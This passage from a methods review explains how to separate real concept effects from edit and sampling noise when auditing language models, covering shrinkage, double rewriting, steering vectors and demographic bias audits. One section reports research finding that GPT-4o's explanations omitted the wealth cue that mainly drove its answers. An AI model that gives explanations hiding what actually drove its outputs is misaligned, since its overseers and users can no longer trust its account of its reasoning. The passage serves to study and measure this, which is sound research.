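Here τᵢ is the individual concept effect, eᵢ is edit noise and sᵢ is sampling noise. Edit noise comes from unintended changes in the counterfactual input. Sampling noise appears when a language model draws its answers at random, because a limited number of answers only roughly estimates how often the model gives each one.

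The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. If the three parts are uncorrelated across inputs, the covariances are zero and

Var(d) = Var(τ) + Var(e) + Var(s)

If a model gives an answer with probability p, sampling noise gives the share of that answer among n samples a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.5 before and after the edit and 50 samples of each version, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √(2 · 0.25/50) = 0.10. Four times as many samples would halve this standard deviation. More samples don't reduce edit noise in this way, because the edited text contains the same unintended changes each time the model runs on it.

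The true effect and the edit noise may also be correlated. An editor may have to rewrite more of a text in which the concept plays a large role, which would increase both. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, allows for this. Its bound on the error from imperfect rewrites includes cross terms between the intended and unintended changes.

Which changes count as edit noise depends on the question. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) compares content that an algorithm showed a user with content that it might have shown instead. The two items differ in a target feature, such as friendliness, and in whatever tends to accompany it. The estimated effect is averaged over users and pairs of items and includes the effect of the accompanying changes. A platform that wants to make its chatbot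 friendlier needs this combined effect, but for an auditor who wants to know the effect of friendliness alone, the accompanying changes are errors.

### A worked example

Suppose the true effects of a concept have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that edit noise and sampling noise together have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, and that everything is normally distributed and uncorrelated. The variance of the measured effects is then 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025, and 90% of it is noise.

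| | True effects | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.158 |
| Share below zero | 2.3% | 26% |
| Negative contribution | 0.0004 | 0.025 |

Zero is two standard deviations below the mean of the true effects but only 0.63 standard deviations below the mean of the measured ones. An auditor who treated the measurements as true effects would report that the concept lowers the score for a quarter of the inputs. Only about 5% of the inputs with a negative measurement have a negative true effect. The measured negative contribution, which counts positive effects as zero, is about 60 times the true one.

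The average is still correct because the noise in this example has a mean of zero. If the editor also corrected typos in every text and this raised the model's predictions, the noise would have a positive mean and the average would be too high, however many inputs the auditor used.

### Paraphrases as a measure of noise

One way to measure the noise an edit introduces is to make another edit of similar size that should have no effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence, which changed about the same share of the text, did so in 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps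 and 6.0% after paraphrases, a small but statistically significant difference.

The paraphrases have to alter as much of the text as the edit does. In a test on medical triage questions, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text the paraphrases altered rose from 5% to 60%.

Repeating an unchanged prompt is a weaker check, because it measures only sampling noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses such repeats to study language models that stand in for survey respondents. It changes one field of each respondent's profile and divides the mean shift in the answers by the standard deviation of the shifts. With 100 respondents, this ratio would be about 0.09 in absolute value even if the change had no effect. Yang and colleagues compared repeats with paraphrases on the triage questions, using edits to gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations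 of edit, question and model, the edit's effect was larger than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 it was not significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

These comparisons could miss a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which would overstate the noise. The share of changed answers also counts changes in both directions, so random changes don't cancel out. Using a signed measure on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, they found that changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds that a 32-billion-parameter model chose "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Yet gender swaps changed the model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

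The auditor can also use paraphrases to estimate the true variance. In the worked example, the variance would be 0.025 for the concept edits and 0.0225 for the paraphrases, so the estimated true variance would be the difference, 0.0025. This method assumes that both kinds of edit are equally noisy, and it needs a lot of data. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the concept-edit variance alone is about 0.0036, which is larger than the estimated true variance itself. The auditor would need roughly 1,450 inputs for that estimate to be two standard errors from zero.

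### Several edits of the same input

If an auditor obtains m independent edits of each input, the true effect is the same every time but the noise is different. This makes it possible to separate the two:

1. For each input, calculate the variance of its m measured effects. The average of these variances over all inputs estimates the noise variance, σ².
2. Average the m measured effects for each input, then calculate the variance of these averages across inputs. This estimates Var(τ) + σ²/m.
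3. Subtract σ²/m from the result of step 2 to get the true variance.

With two edits per input, the covariance between the first and second measurements gives the true variance directly. In the worked example, the correlation between the two measurements would be only 0.1. An auditor who saw such a low correlation would know that a single measurement gives very little information about an input.

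When the total number of edits is fixed, making more edits of each of fewer inputs can give a more precise estimate of the true variance. With 1,000 edits and a true variance of 0.0025, two edits of each of 500 inputs would give a standard error of about 0.0011. Ten edits of each of 100 inputs would reduce it to about 0.0007.

The edits must be independent, though. If one language model writes all ten versions and removes the slang from each, the effect of removing slang will appear in all ten measurements, and the calculation will treat it as part of the true effect. A similar problem arises if the auditor samples the model's answers to the original text once and reuses them in every comparison, because all m differences then share the sampling noise in those answers. Drawing new answers to the original for each comparison avoids this.

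### Shrinkage

Once the auditor knows the two variances, they can improve the estimate for each input by pulling it toward the overall mean:

estimate = mean + k · (measured effect − mean)

k = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + σ²/m)

The measured effect is the average over the input's m edits. The factor k is the share of the measured effect's variance that comes from true effects. With one edit per input, k is 0.0025/0.025 = 0.1, so a measured effect of −0.20 gives an estimated true effect of 0.10 + 0.1 · (−0.30) = 0.07. The true effect is most likely positive and slightly below the average of 0.10. With nine edits k is 0.5, and it takes 81 edits to reach 0.9.

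In this example, shrinkage reduces the typical error of a raw measurement from 0.15 to 0.047. But an auditor who ignored the measurements and guessed 0.10 for every input would do almost as well, with a typical error of 0.05, because shrinkage can't add information that the measurements lack.

Shrunken estimates also misrepresent heterogeneity, because they vary too little. With one edit per input, their standard deviation is only 0.016, compared with 0.05 for the true effects and 0.158 for the raw measurements. Almost none of them would be negative, although 2.3% of the true effects are. The estimated true variance is a better guide to the spread than a histogram of either the raw or the shrunken effects.

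Pulling every estimate toward one mean also makes little sense if the inputs fall into distinct groups. In the earlier CV model, a career break changed the score by +0.3 for one type of job and −0.3 for the other. With noise of 0.15 and an even split, k would be 0.8, and the estimates would centre on +0.24 and −0.24. An auditor who knew the type of job would do better to pull each estimate toward the mean for that type.

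### Rewriting twice

Repeated edits and shrinkage do not remove an error that every edit shares. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) address this problem for reward models, which score a language model's responses as a stand-in for human preferences. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses to change one attribute, and found that it also corrected typing errors.

They rewrite the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. One of their examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to the reward model. The original scores −7.6. The first rewrite starts with a consonant, has no typing errors and scores −5.6. Comparing it with the original would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second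 rewrite starts with a vowel again, still has no typing errors and also scores −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions:

- The unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute changes. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typing errors when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative.
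- The reward is a sum, a(w, z) + b(ξ), where w is the attribute, z stands for the features that rewriting leaves alone and ξ for those that it may change. Typing errors must therefore cost the same in a positive review as in a negative one.

Take a response that has the attribute, so w = 1. The first rewrite sets w to 0 and gives the changeable features some value ξ₁. The second sets w back to 1 and gives them a value ξ₂. The difference in reward is

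δ = [a(1, z) + b(ξ₂)] − [a(0, z) + b(ξ₁)]

= [a(1, z) − a(0, z)] + [b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁)]

The difference between the two a terms is the true effect for this response, because a perfect edit would leave ξ unchanged and the b terms would cancel. The difference between the two b terms is the off-target error. Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, b(ξ₁) and b(ξ₂) have the same mean, so the error averages to zero. With a single rewrite, the error would be b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁), where ξ₀ describes the original text. If the original was full of typing errors, this error would have a negative mean.

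Averaging δ over many responses therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect. The theorem also shows that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if rewards are bounded and the responses are a random sample. The same holds for the separate averages over responses that originally had the attribute and those that did not.

Each difference is still noisy. If b has variance v after each rewrite and the two draws are independent, the off-target error has variance 2v. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the noise would rise from 0.15 per rewrite to 0.21 for the difference, and about 32% of the measured effects would be negative instead of 26%. Double rewriting can therefore correct the average while making the individual effects look more heterogeneous. But if GPT-4o corrects every typing error each time, b(ξ₁) and b(ξ₂) are equal and this error disappears.

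Because the proof holds for each response separately, δ is also an unbiased estimate of that response's individual effect. An auditor could repeat the double rewriting several times and average the results, but would have to pay for two rewrites each time. For 25,000 film reviews, both rewrites together cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

In one test of the method, typing errors were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the estimate from single rewrites grew more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Another test measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be about zero. Both estimates were near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted as long reviews were made more likely to be positive.

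Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and some of their own examples violate them. One response calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but is labelled as having negative sentiment. The original scores 0.100 and the rewrite with positive sentiment scores 0.102. The second rewrite, meant to restore the original sentiment, calls the soup a "disappointing example" and scores 0.051. The estimated effect rises from 0.002 with a single rewrite to 0.052 with double rewriting because the second rewrite is far more negative than the original. Double rewriting cancels unintended changes, but it can't correct a mislabelled or poorly defined concept.

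### Sharing information across questions

Another approach is to borrow information from other inputs. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether language models' explanations of their answers are faithful, meaning that they mention the concepts that influenced the answers.

For each multiple-choice question, GPT-4o lists the concepts in the text and writes versions that remove a concept or, in some cases, swap its value between two people. The model under test then answers the original and each edited version 50 times. The effect of an edit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers:

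KL = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) is its probability after the edit. If a concept has several edits, its effect is their average.

A KL divergence is never negative. In a question with two possible answers, moving the probability of one answer from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a divergence of 0.082, and so does moving it from 0.5 to 0.3. As with the mean absolute effect, neither opposite effects nor noise can cancel in an average. Even if an edit has no effect, 50 sampled answers to each version will differ by chance. When all k possible answers are fairly common, the divergence calculated from n sampled answers to each version will then average about (k − 1)/n, which is 0.04 for three possible answers and n = 50.

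Matton and colleagues reduce the sampling noise with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects in a dataset together. For each edit, the log-odds of an answer y relative to a baseline answer are

α + β · I

where I is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one. The shift β is specific to the question, the edit and the answer. The model assumes that the shifts for all concepts in a category, such as people's social identity, come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_K, which it estimates from the data. Concepts in the same category thus share information about how large their effects tend to be. Because the mean is zero, the direction can differ from question to question.

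For example, with two equally likely answers and 50 samples of each version, the standard error of the shift is about 0.4. If the observed shift is 1.0 and σ_K is 0.2, because other edits in the category had little effect, the shrinkage factor is about 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, and the estimate falls to about 0.2. If σ_K is 0.8, the estimate is about 0.8.

Letting the direction vary made sense. One question is about which of two people at a party was acting calmly and reasonably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the person who was talking softly 26% of the time when that person was a man and 5% of the time when that person was a woman. GPT-3.5 chose the woman more often than the man in both versions. The broad categories are a weakness. Matton and colleagues merged 40 categories into three for one dataset, so race, wealth and disability all share one σ_K. If only one of these affects a model's answers,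 the estimates of its effects will shrink too much.

The hierarchical model also does not correct for edit noise. Each edit produces one text, and β includes the effect of everything that changed in it. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each of their two datasets and found errors in 6% of one sample and 10% of the other. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to change only people's race but also changed their gender. These rates cover only visible mistakes, and the paraphrasing experiments suggest that harmless-looking changes can also alter answers.

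### What Matton and colleagues found

The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from a social-bias benchmark and 30 from medical licensing exams. Each model gave 14,900 answers for the social-bias questions and 17,200 for the medical ones. One social-bias question describes a rich man and a low-income man who have signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man is asking for help with the measurements, and the rich man is double-checking the oven temperature. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent". The table shows each concept's effect, followed by the share of explanations that cited it as an influence.

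| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the men were doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
| Activity they signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Wealth status | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |

Wealth status had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question. When the men's wealth was removed from the text, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. Their explanations had attributed the original answer to the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without the information about wealth. Swapping the men's wealth made both GPT models more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. The KL divergence does not show which answer became more likely, so Matton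 and colleagues had to look at the answers themselves.

The effects of 0.03 for Claude are probably indistinguishable from zero, because noise biases the estimates upward.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite those concepts. A dataset's score is the mean of its questions' scores. A second hierarchical model estimates both scores, and the brackets below give 90% credible intervals.

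| Model | Bake-sale question | All social-bias questions | All medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 (0.17 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 (−0.92 to 0.28) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (−0.18 to 1.00) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-4o's explanations were fairly faithful on average but probably misleading on the bake-sale question. The score for that question depends on only three concepts, so its interval is very wide. The plain correlation for GPT-4o in the first table is −0.50, and sharing information with the other questions raises it to −0.34.

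The dataset scores are more precise, but their intervals overlap so much that GPT-3.5's lead is uncertain. Matton and colleagues found that the models' ranking on social-bias questions stayed the same when they resampled between 5 and 30 questions. But all the samples came from the same 30 questions, so the check does not show how the models would rank on others. All three models scored 0.95 on the five questions that had fairly objective answers.

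### Newer models

Matton and colleagues also tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on the social-bias questions, where it scored 0.81. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) later applied a modified version of the measure to three newer open-weight models. On 100 questions from the same benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B 0.62. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses a similar score for clinical questions and cites Matton and colleagues' work as its closest precedent.

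Luo and colleagues also corrected a source of edit error by renaming the people in the benchmark "Person 1" and "Person 2". The original answer options often describe the people, as in "The man" and "The woman", so editing a concept could rewrite the options. The same choice could then appear under a different letter and look like a change of answer.

Luo and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the total variation distance, which for two possible answers is the absolute change in the probability of either one. It runs from 0 to 1, but like the KL divergence, it has no sign and noise biases it upward. They also dropped the hierarchical model, saying that open-weight models let them collect more samples. But for the social-bias questions they drew only 30 answers per version, fewer than the 50 in the original study. With 30 answers per version and two equally likely answers, an edit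 that had no effect would still produce an average distance of about 0.10. If noise added the same amount to every concept's effect, the correlation would not change, but the amount varies randomly between concepts, which would usually weaken the correlation.

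## How much do concept effects vary across inputs in real models?

In real models, the measured effect of changing a concept often differs widely between inputs, and for some inputs it is in the opposite direction to the average effect. The evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activations and from audits that give a language model two versions of the same case. Part of the variation comes from how the researchers presented the question, such as which answer they listed first.

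### Steering a model's activations

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to make some behaviour more likely. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on individual inputs in 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Most datasets have about 500 test questions.

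To build a vector, they ran the model on each training question with one answer filled in and then with the other, subtracted the two sets of activations, and averaged the differences. They then added the vector to the activations for new questions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. An input's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these values. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of the vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour by 2. A negative slope means the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

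For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. Tan and colleagues plot the median and spread of the slopes for each dataset. Some datasets with a high median, such as one about accepting correction, had a single cluster of slopes. Datasets with a low median more often had two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. In several datasets, the effect went the wrong way for almost half of the inputs.

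Answer position explains some of these reversals. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply encode "A" or "B". Even so, the vector often worked better when the behaviour was in one position than in the other. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the slope is

0.5 + 1.5 · S

where S is +1 if answer A shows the behaviour and −1 if answer B does. The slopes are then +2.0 and −1.0. With an even split the average is 0.5, and half of the inputs are reversed. If the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the two slopes, each question would come out at +0.5 and there would be no reversals.

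In the real data, the position of the answer showing the behaviour (A or B) and its wording ("Yes" or "No") explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The vector for accepting correction worked better when answer B showed the behaviour, while a vector for self-awareness worked better when answer A did.

### What predicts unreliable steering

Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the behaviour itself. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs in the training activations that steering would be unreliable. The thesis studies Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset.

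One warning sign is disagreement among the activation differences that are averaged into the vector. Suppose two training questions give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same direction. Averaging cancels the second component, which is the larger one in both differences, and leaves only the small component they share. Braun found that datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs.

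The other sign is overlap between the activations for the two answers. Braun projects both sets onto the line through their means and divides the distance between the means by the typical standard deviation. If both sets are normally distributed with equal spread, a ratio of 4 puts about 2% of each set on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a ratio of 1 puts 31% there. Higher ratios also went with fewer reversals. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction describes the behaviour poorly. Changing the training prompts helped little, as seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

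These measures predict which behaviours will have many reversed inputs, but not which inputs will be reversed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines individual prompts where steering failed to make the target the model's most likely output. In the most common type of failure, which made up 30–90% of cases depending on the model family, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. In another 10–27% of failures, the activation was very sensitive to small disturbances. The breakdown does not show how many failures were reversed effects, and a prompt also counts as a failure if steering moved the output in the right direction but not far enough.

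Adding a vector to activations is a different intervention from changing the concept in the input. The text stays the same, so there is no noise from editing it, and researchers can read the logits without sampling answers. But the vector is the same for every input, whereas rewriting a review to make the food good instead of bad changes the activations differently for each review. The vector may also carry unrelated features, or produce activations that no text would produce. So even if steering has the opposite of its intended effect on a question, rewriting the text could still have the expected effect.

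### Counting changes in each direction

Audits of language models usually change the input itself and compare the two decisions. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs, each with and without some concept, and gets these results:

| | Accepted with the concept | Rejected with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without it | 440 | 60 |
| Rejected without it | 60 | 440 |

The concept changed 120 decisions, or 12%, but the acceptance rate is 50% in both versions. The usual test for such data is McNemar's, which uses only the discordant pairs, meaning those in which the decision changed. If b pairs changed one way and c the other, the version in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) is

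χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With 60 changes each way, χ² is 1/120, or 0.008, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 80 decisions had changed one way and 40 the other, with the same total, χ² would be 12.7 and the p-value about 0.0004. McNemar's test detects an imbalance between the two directions, so it does not detect the effect of a concept that changes many decisions equally in both.

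Reporting the two directions separately avoids this. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a positive switch rate, which is the share of negative decisions that become positive, and a negative switch rate, which is the share of positive decisions that become negative. In the table, both rates are 60 out of 500, or 12%.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used McNemar's test to search for concepts that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. A language model proposed the concepts and wrote two versions of each CV, loan application or university application. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, then made the decisions. The search found 52 effects, each based on 766 to 2,500 pairs. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a mean of 3.4, while the two versions received different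 decisions in 5–20% of pairs.

Every average effect of gender favoured women, and every average effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, but the tables do not show how many decisions changed in each direction. We can estimate these counts for examples with a published p-value. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, over 2,500 pairs, so b − c is about 92. The p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a χ² of about 24, which makes b + c about 355. Therefore, about 225 decisions (b) changed in favour of the minority version and about 130 (c) changed against it. The next table gives approximate figures for six examples.

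| Model and task | Favoured version | Pairs | Average effect (points) | Changes with the average | Changes against it | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 1,490 | 6.0 | 120 | 30 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 1,175 | 4.0 | 70 | 20 | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 1,490 | 4.4 | 95 | 30 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 2,191 | 3.5 | 150 | 70 | 32% |
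| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female | 1,290 | 4.3 | 130 | 75 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 2,500 | 3.7 | 225 | 130 | 37% |

Between a fifth and over a third of the changed decisions moved in the opposite direction from the average effect. If all these changes were real effects, the concepts would help many applicants and harm a substantial number of others.

The averages also depend on the task and on the edits. Flawless English raised loan approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points in the three models where Arcuschin and colleagues reported an effect, but it raised acceptances by 21.5 points in a follow-up test on hiring. When they generated the edits for nine hiring concepts three times, each average kept its sign across the three sets. But one effect of gender was 2.0 points in two of the sets and 0.2 in the third.

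### Changes that would happen anyway

The reversed decisions in the table could all be due to chance. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled one answer per version at a temperature of 0.7, where a model can give different answers to the same text. Suppose Claude approved every applicant with a probability of 90.5% in the majority-religion version and 94.2% in the minority-religion version. It would approve only the minority version with a probability of 0.942 · 0.095 = 0.0895, and only the majority version with a probability of 0.905 · 0.058 = 0.0525. Over 2,500 pairs, that gives about 224 pairs of the first kind and 131 of the second. The same counts would therefore arise if the effect were 3.7 points for every applicant and reversed for none.

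Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general formula. If a model says yes with probability p₀ to one version of a case and p₁ to the other, the expected share of changed decisions is

½ · [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The part in square brackets adds up how often the model would give different answers on two runs of the same version. The effect contributes only its square. In the loan example, differences between runs of the same version account for 14.1 of the 14.2 percentage points, and the effect accounts for the remaining 0.1.

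How often a model's decisions change when the input is identical varies a lot between models. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent, a language model that takes several decisions in sequence, ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. They recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. In the main model, decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between identical runs. Across all six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Measuring the effect on a single case therefore requires repeated runs of both versions of the case, although one run of each is enough to test for an average shift.

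*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of hospital triage, offers better evidence of real effects in both directions. It gave five models 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed in gender and first name. The models rated urgency on a five-level scale, and between 9.9% and 43.8% of the ratings changed, depending on the model. The figures below combine two models' rates of change with the ratio of changes in one direction to changes in the other.

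| Model | Rating changed | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |

The net differences are almost equal in size, although Nemotron changed its rating nearly four times as often as Gemini. Gemini's changes went against the net direction 43% of the time, and Nemotron's did so 48% of the time.

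Chance explains little of Gemini's result, since only 0.4% of its ratings changed when Young and Matthews repeated identical inputs. Removing the name, age and gender from the descriptions reduced the share of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, so the changes depended on those details. It is less clear whether gender caused them. When Young and Matthews swapped the gender but kept the name, equal numbers of Gemini's ratings changed in each direction, and they did not compare the changes with those from harmless paraphrases, as Yang and colleagues did. The 0.4% figure also does not apply to Nemotron, whose ratings may be much less stable.

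### Clear and ambiguous cases

A concept's effect can also depend on how strongly the rest of the input determines the answer. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to assign emergency calls a priority from 1 to 5. They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts in English and Mandarin. The transcripts in each pair differed in whether a person appeared to be Muslim, whether a person was male or female, or whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. Each model classified each version 30 times at temperature zero, with varied opening and closing phrases.

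Averaged over models, scenarios and languages, the absolute difference between the two versions' mean scores was 0.015 levels for six scenarios with violence in progress and 0.207 for nine more ambiguous ones. Of the 330 combinations of model, scenario and language, 34 had a difference of at least half a level, all in ambiguous scenarios. In the violent scenarios, the models gave almost every call the same priority, so the cue had little room to change it.

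Like LIBERTy's sensitivity scores, these averages leave out the sign. The signed results for individual scenarios reveal opposite effects:

| Cue and scenario (English) | Average effect on priority |
|---|---|
| Muslim appearance, bag left in a subway station | +0.385 |
| Muslim appearance, loitering near a monument | −0.233 |
| Black suspect, aggressive man outside a bar | +0.116 |
| Black suspect, man following the caller home | −0.220 |

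The effect of Muslim appearance averages only +0.08 over the first two scenarios. It also varied across models. For the abandoned bag, nine of the 11 models raised the priority and one lowered it. For the monument, most of the decrease came from a few models, especially Claude, which lowered the priority by 1.667 levels in English and 2.000 in Mandarin.

Guey and colleagues do not report what share of effects reversed overall. The 330 combinations come from only 15 scenarios, so they show that an effect's sign can depend on the situation, but not how often it would reverse in real emergency calls.

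### The format of the test

The strongest evidence against large demographic effects comes from newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a large Qwen3.5 model. They attached names that signal race and gender to 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Every model rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it in a group of four.

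None of the 36 planned comparisons, across three domains, four demographic groups and three formats, was significant after correction for multiple testing. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). The gap in callbacks was −0.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

That interval excludes effects as large as the 2.7 to 5.1 points by which several models in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring task favoured Black applicants. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models, switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and changed only the name. Arcuschin and colleagues reported the effects that reached significance among dozens of candidate concepts, and this kind of selection tends to exaggerate effect sizes.

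Candidate order affected the rankings about as much as demographics did. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The interval for the difference includes zero, so position did not reliably have the larger effect. The models always ranked four candidates equal when their profiles were otherwise identical, whether they differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. They never ranked all four equal when the profiles differed in quality, so an audit that used only identical profiles would have revealed nothing about the models' preferences.

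The null result is also less complete than it seems from the 36 comparisons. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but their data on lending and triage were too imprecise to do so. More importantly for variation across inputs, all 36 comparisons are of averages, and the study does not report how much effects varied across individual profiles or what share were reversed. A callback gap near zero could therefore result from effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

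Careless comparisons can also make effects appear to vary. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to turn the small advantage for Black applicants into a penalty of 0.32 points. But the Black and white names in that subset were attached to different applications, which had received average ratings of 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to −0.01.

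Other models are more sensitive to wording. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models at temperature zero whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording each question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. In a smaller matched sample, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests, so rewording added about four percentage points. Gan and colleagues also presented the statements in four types of task, and for nine of the 28 pairs of models, which model appeared more biased depended on the task.

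Noise alone also produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest scores when more groups are compared. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, measures this gap among six groups and warns that the noise baseline must also use six. If scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two groups and 2.5 for six. An auditor who compared a six-group gap with the difference between two repeated runs would mistake noise for an effect.

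Variation across inputs is therefore not necessarily due to the concept. To find out how much of it is, an auditor can test the same inputs in several formats and check whether the effect reverses on the same ones each time. In the steering example, swapping the answers' positions would change which questions showed a reversed effect, which would identify answer position as the cause.

Guey and colleagues' results in English and Mandarin provide a partial check of this kind. Across 55 combinations of model and scenario for each type of cue, the correlation between the effects in the two languages was 0.56 for religious appearance, 0.45 for race and 0.30 for gender. If the effects vary equally in both languages, each correlation equals the share of variance that the languages have in common, so roughly half of the variation for religion and race, and less than a third for gender, would persist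 across languages. The rest could come from the language, from the local details that the translator adapted, or from noise.

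## How are effects estimated for subgroups of inputs?

If some of the variation in concept effects is real, an auditor will want to know which inputs a concept helps and which it harms. Conditional concept effects, which are the average effects among inputs that share stated features, partly answer this. Most methods for estimating them come from research on medical and social treatments, and researchers have tried only some of these methods on concepts.

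### The finest average that features support

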